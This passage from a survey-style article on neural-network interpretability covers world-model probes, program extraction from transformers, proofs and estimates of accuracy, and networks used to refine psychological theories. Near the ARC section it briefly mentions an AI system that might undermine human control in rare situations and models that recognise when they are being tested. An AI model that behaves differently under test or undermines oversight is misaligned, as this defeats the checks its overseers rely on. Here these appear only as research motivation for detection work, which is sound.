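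By these criteria, OthelloGPT arguably has a world model. The board is not a simple function of the moves, since one move can flip tiles in several directions. It can't be worked out from the output either, because many different boards allow the same legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board changes its predictions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that the model also relies on brittle heuristics, and say that the board representation explains only part of its behaviour. Their definition requires the network to represent the state of the world, but not to simulate the effects of actions. The definition also doesn't depend on accuracy, so they see no reason to call a lookup table a model of noughts and crosses, even if it predicted every position perfectly.

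A network can contain information that it doesn't use, and this matters in practice. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents to steer a hidden automaton into a target state. The agents chose about half of the input symbols, the rest were random, and the only reward came at the end. Allchin knew the automaton, and so could compare each agent's reward with the best possible result and probe the agent for the current state. Some agents encoded the state but still played badly. A few earned high rewards without encoding it, so success alone does not prove that an agent has learned the state. The hardest automata were those in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, such as the one that tracks whether the number of 1s is odd. In 86 of 103 such cases, the probe could not recover the state well enough, although the same type of network could learn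 it when given the right answer at every step.

### Testing what a network learns next

A third question is whether a network's knowledge shapes how it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that this is the real test of a world model, because scientists use their models to draw conclusions from small amounts of data. A few examples never determine a general rule, so any learner has to favour some rules over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. A network that has learned Othello's board should favour rules that depend on the board.

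Their inductive bias probe measures this from the outside. (Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not read activations.) For a task with a limited number of states, it works as follows:

1. Choose a world model that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. In Othello, x is a list of moves and φ(x) is the resulting board.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small dataset of inputs with the labels of their states.
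3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on the dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

If two lists of moves lead to the same board, a network that relies on the board should always give them the same label. If they lead to different boards, their labels should agree only by chance. Writing m(x) for the prediction, the two scores are

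R-IB = P[m(x) = m(x′)], for pairs with the same state

D-IB = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′)], for pairs with different states

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary because a network that gave every input the same label would score perfectly on R-IB. Unlike linear probes, the method has the advantage of not depending on how the network encodes the state. Linear probes give different results for Othello depending on whether the researcher describes tiles by colour or relative to the player whose turn it is. For the inductive bias probe, the researcher only needs to know whether two boards are the same.

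The Othello test used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The transformer preferred a legal move 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. An identical transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to generalise by board, and had made it more likely to confuse different boards.

The network confused different boards more when they allowed the same legal moves (D-IB of 0.46) than when they did not (0.63). It apparently groups boards by what a player can do next, which is all its training required. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the whole board, its drawings often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves.

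The paper's own transfer tests gave more favourable results. In one, the networks were fine-tuned to judge which colour has more tiles, which cannot be determined from the legal moves alone. The transformer reached 95.6% accuracy with earlier training on Othello and 75.4% without it. When judging whether black has more pieces in the top or bottom half of the board, it reached 96.5% and 85.5%. Training on moves had evidently taught the transformer something useful about the board. Network designs with better combined scores on the inductive bias probe tended to do better on these tasks, but the low scores do not mean that what the networks had learned about the board was no help.

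### Kepler without Newton

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect). In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and the same law applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned Newton's law or only how to predict orbits.

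The inductive bias probe suggested that the answer was no. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, and it did poorly on our solar system. They ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five samples of simulated solar systems to find out what law the predictions followed. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², but the search returned a different formula for each sample, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true state, the search returned the correct law every time. The language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did mostly poorly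 when given a planet's positions and a few of the force values, although the prompt did not identify the values as forces.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on separate rules of thumb rather than one law. The failure to find Newton's law is clear, but the five formulas are weaker evidence that the transformer uses five separate rules. All five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, and an automated search can fit quite different expressions to predictions that follow no simple formula.

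Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those for distant bins, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. When Liu and colleagues examined the published network, the best linear readout of a bin's position had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A network needs accurate positions to compute distances, which it needs to compute gravity.

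They therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, using simpler data with one planet orbiting a fixed sun. They added noise to the inputs during training to make the predictions more stable, because small errors in such networks build up until the planet flies off or falls into the sun. Then they varied how many past positions the network could use.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
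|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

The network given a long history of positions encoded the ellipse, as Kepler would have done, while the one given only two positions, which are all that Newton's equations need, encoded the force. The network with the long history predicted more accurately, so accuracy would have been a poor guide to which one had learned the deeper law.

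This reply changes how to read the original result, because a network can organise its predictions around ellipses and still fail a test for Newton's law. A low score therefore rules out one world model but does not show that the network has none. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only a model that someone has specified.

The evidence for a Newtonian network is weaker than the R² of 0.999 suggests, however. Over a short time step,

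next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that predicts the next position from the last two has therefore almost computed the acceleration, and the force on the planet is proportional to the acceleration. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg place a condition on outputs to catch cases much like this one. The ellipse is arguably the more informative finding, because its shape is not a simple function of the next position.

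Liu and colleagues also used linear probes, which showed that the force is present in the network, but not that the network uses it or would draw on it when learning a new task. Vafa and colleagues tested only the learning of new tasks, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Researchers could connect the two results by applying the inductive bias probe to the network with two past positions. This would show whether that network can learn new functions of the force from a handful of examples, which Vafa and colleagues' transformer could not do.

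## Can the learned computation be written as a program and proved to work?

A program describes the whole computation, whereas a swap or a probe tests one variable at a time. People can read the program, run it on inputs the network has never received, and sometimes prove that it always gives the right answer. Researchers first obtained such descriptions from recurrent networks, as automata.

### Automata from recurrent networks

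In the 1990s, Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and others trained small recurrent networks to accept or reject strings according to a rule, then tried to recover the rule from the network. They divided the range of each neuron into intervals, which split the space of activations into a grid of boxes, and treated each box as a state. They fed in symbols, recorded which box each symbol led to, and merged states that behaved alike. Choosing the grid was difficult because a coarse grid puts activations that the network treats differently in the same box, and a fine one has too many boxes. Even with two intervals per neuron, a network of 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ boxes.

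Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, divided the network's activations into regions and refined them as needed, instead of fixing a grid in advance. They used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular string follows the rule, which they answered by running the network on the string. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct. To answer that, they started with a few coarse regions and compared the moves between them with the moves in the automaton. When the two disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If the automaton was wrong, the string served as a counterexample. Otherwise, the regions were too coarse, and the method split one of them.

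The search also found strings that networks got wrong despite perfect scores on their training and test data. The search does not prove that the final automaton and the network agree on every string, because the regions only approximate the network.

An automaton is an awkward description of a transformer, which can read every earlier position instead of carrying one state forward. The programming language RASP fits the architecture better, with its "select", "aggregate" and element-wise operations.

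### A transformer as a program

Theorists had shown that transformers can run RASP programs, and a tool called Tracr compiles such programs into transformer weights. Neither result shows that ordinary training produces them. Huang and colleagues therefore worked in the opposite direction, from trained weights to a program. They defined a dialect called D-RASP, in which attention works as it does in a transformer. A program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position's number. "Select" compares a variable q at position i with a variable k at an earlier position s, using a table of numbers A:

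score(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

"Aggregate" turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and averages some variable v with them:

output(i) = Σ weight(i, s) v(s)

weight(i, s) = exp(score(i, s)) / Σ exp(score(i, s′))

The translation relies on the residual stream being a sum. At the input, the stream is E·token + P·position, where E and P are the learned encodings. An attention head multiplies two such sums together through a learned matrix M:

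(E·token + P·position)ᵀ M (E·token + P·position)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each becomes one "select" with its own table. The token-with-token table is EᵀME, which has one row and one column for each symbol, so a person can look up how strongly "b" attends to "a". The description no longer includes the hidden numbers of the stream, which have no obvious meaning individually. The same procedure then applies to the next layer.

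Layer normalisation, the rescaling step that transformers apply to the stream, breaks this algebra. It divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the numbers at once, so the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues replace

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) × γ + β

with

(x − mean) × γ′ + β

where γ′ is constant. If the replacement leaves the outputs unchanged, they prove that a D-RASP program exists with exactly the same outputs as the transformer, and the proof gives a recipe for writing it down. In practice, they adjust γ′ by training and check how many of the network's predictions survive.

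The resulting program is exact but very long because every path through the attention heads gets its own variable. With four heads per layer, the number of variables can grow tenfold at each layer, from 2 to 20, 200 and then 2,000. Each head in the fourth layer then needs a "select" line for every pair among the 2,000 variables, which is 4 million lines. The full program for one such network has 16,201,616 lines.

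### Pruning the program

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the predictions similar to the original network's. They replace whatever a closed gate removes with a constant. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they prune large groups first and expand only what is left.

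Next they try to replace the learned tables and functions with simple primitives from a library. One primitive selects positions where two variables are equal, another selects the position just before the current one, and a third replaces the largest number in a list with 1 and the rest with 0. If no primitive works, a person can still inspect the table, since its rows and columns usually stand for symbols or positions.

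Huang and colleagues test each program by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counts towards the task. They choose the shortest program that reaches at least 90%.

For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, pruning cut the 16,201,616 lines to 3. A one-layer network trained on the same task started with 56 lines and also ended with 3. Both 3-line results are the symbol-counting program described earlier.

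### Copying a string

A longer program came from a network that copies strings in which no token repeats. The network receives a start marker, the tokens 14, 23, 6 and 9, and a separator, and must then output 14, 23, 6, 9 and an end marker. The extracted program does the following:

1. Store at each position the token that comes just before it.
2. Find the position whose stored token equals the current token.
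3. Output the token at that position.

Suppose the network has already output 14 and 23, so the current token is 23. In the original string, the position that has 23 stored holds 6, so the program outputs 6. Special entries in the tables make the program output the first token after the separator. A constant that slightly favours the end marker makes the program output it when nothing else scores highly.

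The tokens must be unique because if 23 appeared twice in the string, step 2 would find two positions and the program would average the tokens there. Researchers already knew this mechanism from language models, where they call it an induction head, and theorists had proposed that a transformer would copy such strings this way. Here an automatic procedure recovered the mechanism from the weights.

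Other programs are just as easy to follow. To sort a list, the network attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than the current one and outputs the smallest of them. If no larger number exists, its attention spreads out, and it outputs the end marker. To check brackets nested up to four deep, the network computes what share of the text so far consists of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. It allows another opening bracket only if

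opening − closing < 4 × start marker

The start marker appears exactly once, so its share serves as a unit for turning the other shares back into counts.

### Which networks could be decompiled?

Huang and colleagues trained networks of one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Eleven tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting and copying. Another 17 were formal languages, meaning sets of strings that follow a rule, such as "no three zeros in a row".

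| Tasks | Best network on longer inputs | Number | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Worked | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | Failed | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Worked | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | Failed | 3 | 0 |

This pattern fits a conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. A short program treats inputs of every length the same way. A network that breaks down on longer inputs has probably learned something else, and if so, there is no short program to find. In the networks that broke down, the constant version of layer normalisation changed the outputs too much, and most of them needed a large share of their connections even with the original normalisation restored.

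Another possibility is that the networks compute something simple on short inputs, and the method fails only because their answers to long ones are erratic. Huang and colleagues tested this with six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. When they required the program to match the network only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, three of the six could be decompiled. The other three still could not, so their computation seems to be complicated even on short inputs.

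The link between generalising and having a short program is looser than the table suggests. Of ten copies of a network trained to copy strings without repeated pairs of tokens, all ten worked on longer inputs but only seven could be decompiled. On another task, two of ten copies could be decompiled although none passed the test on longer inputs. The five formal languages for which decompilation failed also show that the method can cause the failure. Networks for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep could be decompiled, but the network for depth 3 could not, although it handled long inputs perfectly, because its layer normalisation could not be made constant. A failed decompilation therefore doesn't by itself show whether the network has no short program or the method failed to find one.

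Retraining from different random starting points gave some evidence that the program is unique. On the most-frequent-symbol task, ten networks had seven different sets of surviving connections but all gave the same program, because a program does not record which head performs a step. This removes one source of the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted in their XOR networks, but the search stops at one good program without checking whether others fit equally well.

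Huang and colleagues do not expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, because its training data is so varied. They think it might contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest.

### Reading a network that an AI wrote

In November 2026, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute had AI agents do the decompiling. Their paper, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, followed up an MIT report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write out the 20,486 weights of a network that plays a small version of the video game Breakout. Astra did so in a single reply, without running any code.

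Goworek and colleagues gave one of these networks to two agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra itself, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The agents had the weights, the rules and the game's source code, and could analyse the weights with Python, but they could not run the network or simulate the game. Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, the same as the network.

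The two agents also agreed on how the network works. In the first layer, two units detect the ball's direction and four compute where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the walls. The second layer steers the paddle to that spot. The network ignores the bricks. This explanation matches the plan Astra described when it wrote the weights. The agents could also translate badly written networks, including one that scored only 1 point, and reproduce those networks' mistakes.

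The match is closer than anything Huang and colleagues report, but the problem was much easier. Astra designed a strategy first and then encoded it, so a short program existed from the start. Only 815 of the network's weights are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Weights of up to 1,000 make the units in the second layer behave like on/off switches. By contrast, a network trained on the game by reinforcement learning spreads its computation across nearly all its weights, which have a typical size of 0.08.

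Results on trained networks were weaker. Goworek and colleagues designed three new games and trained networks to play them. Astra could identify from the weights where objects appear on the board, which a simple heatmap also shows. It mostly missed how the games work, such as what each action does.

Some tasks may have no short program. When Astra was asked to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, the networks it produced were right about 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit scores 82%, and a trained network of the same size scores 97%. People use neural networks for such tasks largely because nobody has managed to write a short program for them, though Astra's failure does not prove that none exists.

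### From tests to proofs

Agreement on 49,189 states, or on 90% of sampled strings, leaves other inputs unchecked. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, that takes 16.8 million runs, and each extra number in the list multiplies the number of runs by 64. This proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

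Knowing the mechanism makes a shorter proof possible. These transformers give more attention to larger numbers and then copy what they attend to. A proof can therefore bound how little attention the largest number could receive and how much the attention on other numbers could affect the answer. This requires checking combinations of only a few numbers at a time instead of complete lists. The guarantee is looser, however, because the proof assumes the worst case at each step.

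Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter lower limits on accuracy. The quality of an explanation can therefore be measured by how much it shortens the proof and how much accuracy the proof still guarantees. The main obstacle was noise in the trained weights, which contain many small irregularities that have no pattern and mostly cancel out in practice. Without a brief description of these irregularities, a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which their errors all add up.

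### Estimating accuracy without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, asks for an estimate instead of a proof. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) says that explaining a trained network amounts to estimating how well it performs by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC judges these estimates in two ways. The practical test compares an estimate's error with the error from random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. The stricter test, called surprise accounting, measures in bits how much the explanation leaves to chance.

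For instance, suppose a network chooses among ten numbers and is right 95% of the time. Estimating its accuracy at 10%, as if it guessed at random, takes no computation but leaves the real accuracy very surprising. A better explanation would draw on the weights, but each coincidence found there and left unexplained adds to the total surprise. A coincidence with a chance of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

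AlgZoo is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights), which ARC released in January 2026 as test cases. The ones it has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest. They are recurrent networks with very simple equations:

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

output scores = W_oh hₙ

Here h is the activation, x is the next number, and the three W's hold all the weights.

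| Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Almost 100% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

With two inputs, the second largest is the smaller one. ReLU networks are linear in pieces, so the difference between the two output scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive a₀ and a₁ that change from piece to piece. The network is right whenever this difference has the same sign as x₀ − x₁, so it can go wrong only in the thin wedge between the lines a₀x₀ = a₁x₁ and x₀ = x₁. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the wedge's share of a full circle. If a₁ were 0.1% larger than a₀ in one of the two pieces that matter, and equal to it in the other, the network would fail about once in 12,600 attempts. ARC's calculation for the real network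 gave about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, where sampling would need tens of thousands of runs, and the explanation used about 40 bits.

Checking pieces one by one becomes impractical for long sequences, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the 32-parameter network, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many pieces together. Their estimate roughly matched the one from sampling. They also understood the network well enough to design a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

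The researchers could not fully explain the 432-parameter network, though they learned a good deal about it. Several of its neurons track the largest number seen so far, or the largest number with one position left out. They used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But they could not use their findings to produce an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that is competitive with sampling, so Hilton considers the explanation incomplete. By this standard, a formula that fits the recorded activations is also not enough unless someone can derive it from the weights.

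This definition is demanding, and some people may not need an explanation that meets it. A person could understand the leave-one-out trick, predict many of the network's answers and still be unable to calculate that it fails 4.7% of the time. An estimate could also be accurate without making sense to a person. Hilton accepts this, and says ARC's approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not interpretability.

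The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants such estimates because they could reveal failures too rare for testing to find. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives the example of asking whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system many times may not answer this if the system can tell that it is being tested. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the programme's underlying conjecture that reasoning from the weights can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable information about how the weights arose.

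So far, the evidence for the conjecture comes mainly from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the average and spread of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes the distribution of the activations. They also track higher-order terms that measure how far this distribution departs from a bell curve. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best methods were around 10 to 100 times more accurate than sampling using the same amount of compute.

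The advantage was largest for rare events. With a budget equal to 5,695 samples, sampling will almost certainly miss an event that happens once in 570,000 runs, so it can't usefully estimate the event's probability. The calculated probabilities were still within about 30%. However, the method depends on random weights. Training gives the weights structure, and Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem.

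### Checking a simpler substitute

Another way to get a guarantee is to replace the network with something that existing tools can check. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this for networks that control games and simple machines. Its method, VIPER, trains a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation that ends in an action. The tree learns by imitating the network. As the tree plays, VIPER records the action the network would have taken in each situation the tree reaches, and adds these examples to the next round of training. It gives extra weight to situations in which a wrong action would lead to a much worse result.

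The trees performed as well as the networks they imitated. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The proofs apply only to the trees. A developer who uses a tree in place of the network gets the guarantee, but the network may act differently in situations that were not in the tree's training data.

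Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, proved statements about the networks themselves, which they had designed to make this possible. The tasks concern family trees and graphs, such as whether one person is another's uncle. Each network has at most 12 hidden units, and training removes the connections it does not need. The check has two stages:

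1. Divide all possible inputs into cases, and calculate a range that the network's output must stay within in each case. The signs of these ranges give a logical formula.
2. Prove that this formula is equivalent to the intended definition.

For "has a father", one network's output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. A positive output means yes, so the network computes "there is some y who is the father of x". The result holds for families of any size, although training used groups of 10 to 40 people. By contrast, formal methods such as the one in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) give guarantees only for small changes to a particular input.

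Hara and Watanabe trained ten networks for each of 14 tasks. The proof succeeded for 74 of the 100 networks trained on the main tasks and 22 of the 40 trained on supporting tasks, with at least one success for every task. Good test scores did not reliably indicate that the proof would succeed. For the relation "is a sister of", six of the ten networks made no errors on the validation and test data, but the proof succeeded for only one.

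Later networks could also use earlier ones as components. A network that decides whether one point in a graph can be reached from another within six steps combined two earlier networks, one for two steps and one for four. It applied them in the opposite order from the researchers' definition, and the check proved that the order makes no difference.

These proofs need an exact definition of the right answer. The researchers used one throughout to decide which networks to accept, and they also specified which earlier networks each new one could use. An exact definition of "is a sister of" takes one line, but nobody has one for "is a helpful reply" or even "is a picture of a dog", so in those cases a proof could cover only some narrower property of the network.

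### How much understanding is enough?

Interpretability researchers disagree about what to aim for because of the gap between these small networks and the models in daily use. The more ambitious want to understand networks completely. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the goal as a very precise MRI that would fully reveal an AI model's inner workings. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on in a model.

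Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it now works directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for those problems. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and steering, and developing new ones only if these fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods on a Claude model that could recognise when it was being tested. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, earlier led the work that recovered the whole algorithm for modular addition. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably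 dead, because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

One objection is that nobody can predict which basic research will be useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that research on a model's internals is expensive, and that if it has to compete on proxy tasks with methods that don't use the internals, only the work that scores well will continue, even if it produces no understanding.

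This second complaint is weak wherever a proxy task captures what people care about. If a simple prompt works as well as an elaborate analysis, developers should use the prompt. The complaint is stronger for the rare failures that concern ARC, because a failure that never occurs during testing cannot affect the score on a proxy task. But ARC does not yet have a method that finds such failures in trained networks, so for now the complaint is a reason to do the research but not to rely on it.

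The sceptics' case also depends on whether large networks can be understood at all. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that biologists are not discouraged by studying systems they neither designed nor built, whereas people designed neural networks and can inspect every part of them. This is a fair reply to the claim that understanding these networks is impossible, but it barely addresses how long that will take. The pragmatic case rests largely on the expectation that advanced AI will arrive before the work is done.

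ARC has kept to the ambitious goal. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations a bet that directly addresses the core difficulties of alignment. Hilton also criticises the ambitious side for putting too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partially understanding very complex ones. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton proposed matching the accuracy of sampling as a practical intermediate target, but described even that as surprisingly difficult for networks with dozens to hundreds of parameters.

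## Have trained networks led people to new explicit models of a task?

Most of the algorithms researchers have recovered from networks were already familiar. Theorists had proposed the string-copying program before Huang and colleagues extracted it, and the rotation method for modular addition uses school trigonometry. A scientist would gain more from a network that suggested a model nobody had thought of. Such a model has to be explicit enough to write down. It should also predict new data about as well as the network does and be something people were unlikely to find on their own. The best candidates come from psychology, where networks predict choices better than standard theories.

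### Using a network to find a theory's mistakes

Psychologists often improve a theory by studying its residuals, the differences between its predictions and the data. In a very large dataset, though, the largest residuals are often noise. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, compare the theory with a neural network trained on the same data instead. Let f be people's true tendency in each case, g the theory's prediction and y the data, which equal f plus noise with variance σ². The average squared residual is

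E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

Replacing y with the network's prediction f̂ removes the noise term but adds the network's own errors:

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + E[2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²]

The exchange is worthwhile if the last term is smaller than σ², which happens once the network has enough data. Nobody can check this directly, because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had enough data once the network predicted better than the theory.

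They used about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online survey about who a driverless car should kill when it can't save everyone. Their starting theory gives each type of character a value and adds up the values on each side, with penalties for pedestrians who cross illegally and for a side the car must swerve to save.

The theory's prediction differed most from the data in a dilemma where a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people. The theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants made that choice, so the theory was probably right and the data point wrong.

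The largest disagreements between the theory and the network were more useful. In one, the car could stay in its lane and kill a person crossing illegally or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. The theory predicted that 69.9% of participants would choose to kill the person, the network predicted 27.2%, and 30.1% did. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that people come before animals. After four rounds of such changes, the theory's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's, and the theory was still a list of named features with weights.

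People would probably have found the early rules without the network, since the survey's designers had deliberately set people against animals and the young against the old. Some later rules are less obvious. For example, the rule about people and animals failed when the person was a criminal, and in a new experiment participants saved criminals over a dog 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people. Two further experiments mostly confirmed the other effects that the method had suggested, such as more lenient treatment of children who cross illegally without an adult. A psychologist could have thought of any of these effects, but the survey's basic features allow more than 11,000 three-way combinations, and the network helped the researchers decide which ones to examine.

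### Replacing one part of a theory at a time

Residuals show which cases a theory gets wrong, but not which part of the theory is responsible. Researchers can test a part by replacing it with a small network and seeing whether the predictions improve. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study how people learn from rewards. It extends earlier work in which Peterson and colleagues gradually replaced the parts of a classic model of gambling.

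In their task, 862 people repeatedly chose among four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points, and the values drifted over time. The standard theory is a form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a value Q for each option and updates it after each reward r:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

If someone expects 50 points and receives 80, a learning rate α of 0.3 raises their expectation to 59. The best version of this theory predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, compared with 68.3% for a recurrent network and 25% for guessing.

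Eckstein and colleagues then replaced the theory's equations with small networks that could learn almost any rule from the same inputs. Accuracy rose only to 60.8%, and the learned rule for updating values was nearly the same linear rule as before, so the equation was not the weak point. The models that predicted well had separate, flexible memory variables that stored much more information about the past than one running value per option.

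This conclusion assumes that training found the best available rule, but it casts doubt on a whole class of theories at once. The parts that improve the predictions are themselves networks, so it does not supply a finished replacement for those theories.

### Networks small enough to plot

A network with only one or two units is much easier to turn into a theory. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted small networks to the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice. The animals chose between two options whose chances of a reward changed without warning. On every animal dataset, the best network predicted held-out choices better than any of more than 30 existing models. The best networks had one to four units, and larger ones did no better.

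In a network with one unit, a single number describes the animal's preference between options A₁ and A₂:

L = log[P(A₁) / P(A₂)]

Ji-An and colleagues plot how much L changes after each outcome against its current value, so that one plot shows the whole strategy. In a Bayesian model that infers which option is currently better, a failure of A₁ affects L like a success of A₂. In simple reinforcement learning, repeated failures lead to indifference (L = 0). The network fitted to one monkey also moved towards L = 0 after failures, but its learning rate varied with the strength of the current preference, which did not happen in any of the existing models.

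In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices, the value of an unrewarded choice moved towards the value of the other option. Suppose the monkey values one option at 0.8 and the other at 0.3, then chooses the first and gets nothing. In the usual theory, the 0.8 moves towards 0, but in the network it moved towards 0.3. Ji-An and colleagues added this "drift-to-the-other" rule to an ordinary reinforcement learning model, which then did better than versions with conventional forgetting and nearly matched the network.

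This rule meets the first two conditions, and it seems to meet the third, since the models that specialists had built for these tasks did not include it. Another new pattern appeared in tasks where each choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another. After a reward in the unusual place, some rats and mice became indifferent between the options, and animals that showed this effect more strongly tended to perform better (correlation 0.62). Ji-An and colleagues accept that their findings reflect known principles of learning and that some of the gains in accuracy were modest.

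The same plots can correct a mistaken account of an artificial agent. Earlier researchers had concluded that a network trained to earn rewards in one of these tasks planned with a model of how choices lead to outcomes, but its plot looked much more like that of Bayesian inference.

The main drawback is how much data the method needs. The tiny networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the existing models, but people in such experiments usually complete only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's data, then trained a small one to match its predictions for each person. The best small networks for people had 5 to 20 units, too many to plot, so they summarised them with linear equations. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* describes a related method, SPICE, which also fits recurrent networks to behaviour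 and is meant to produce short equations.

### Programs written by a language model

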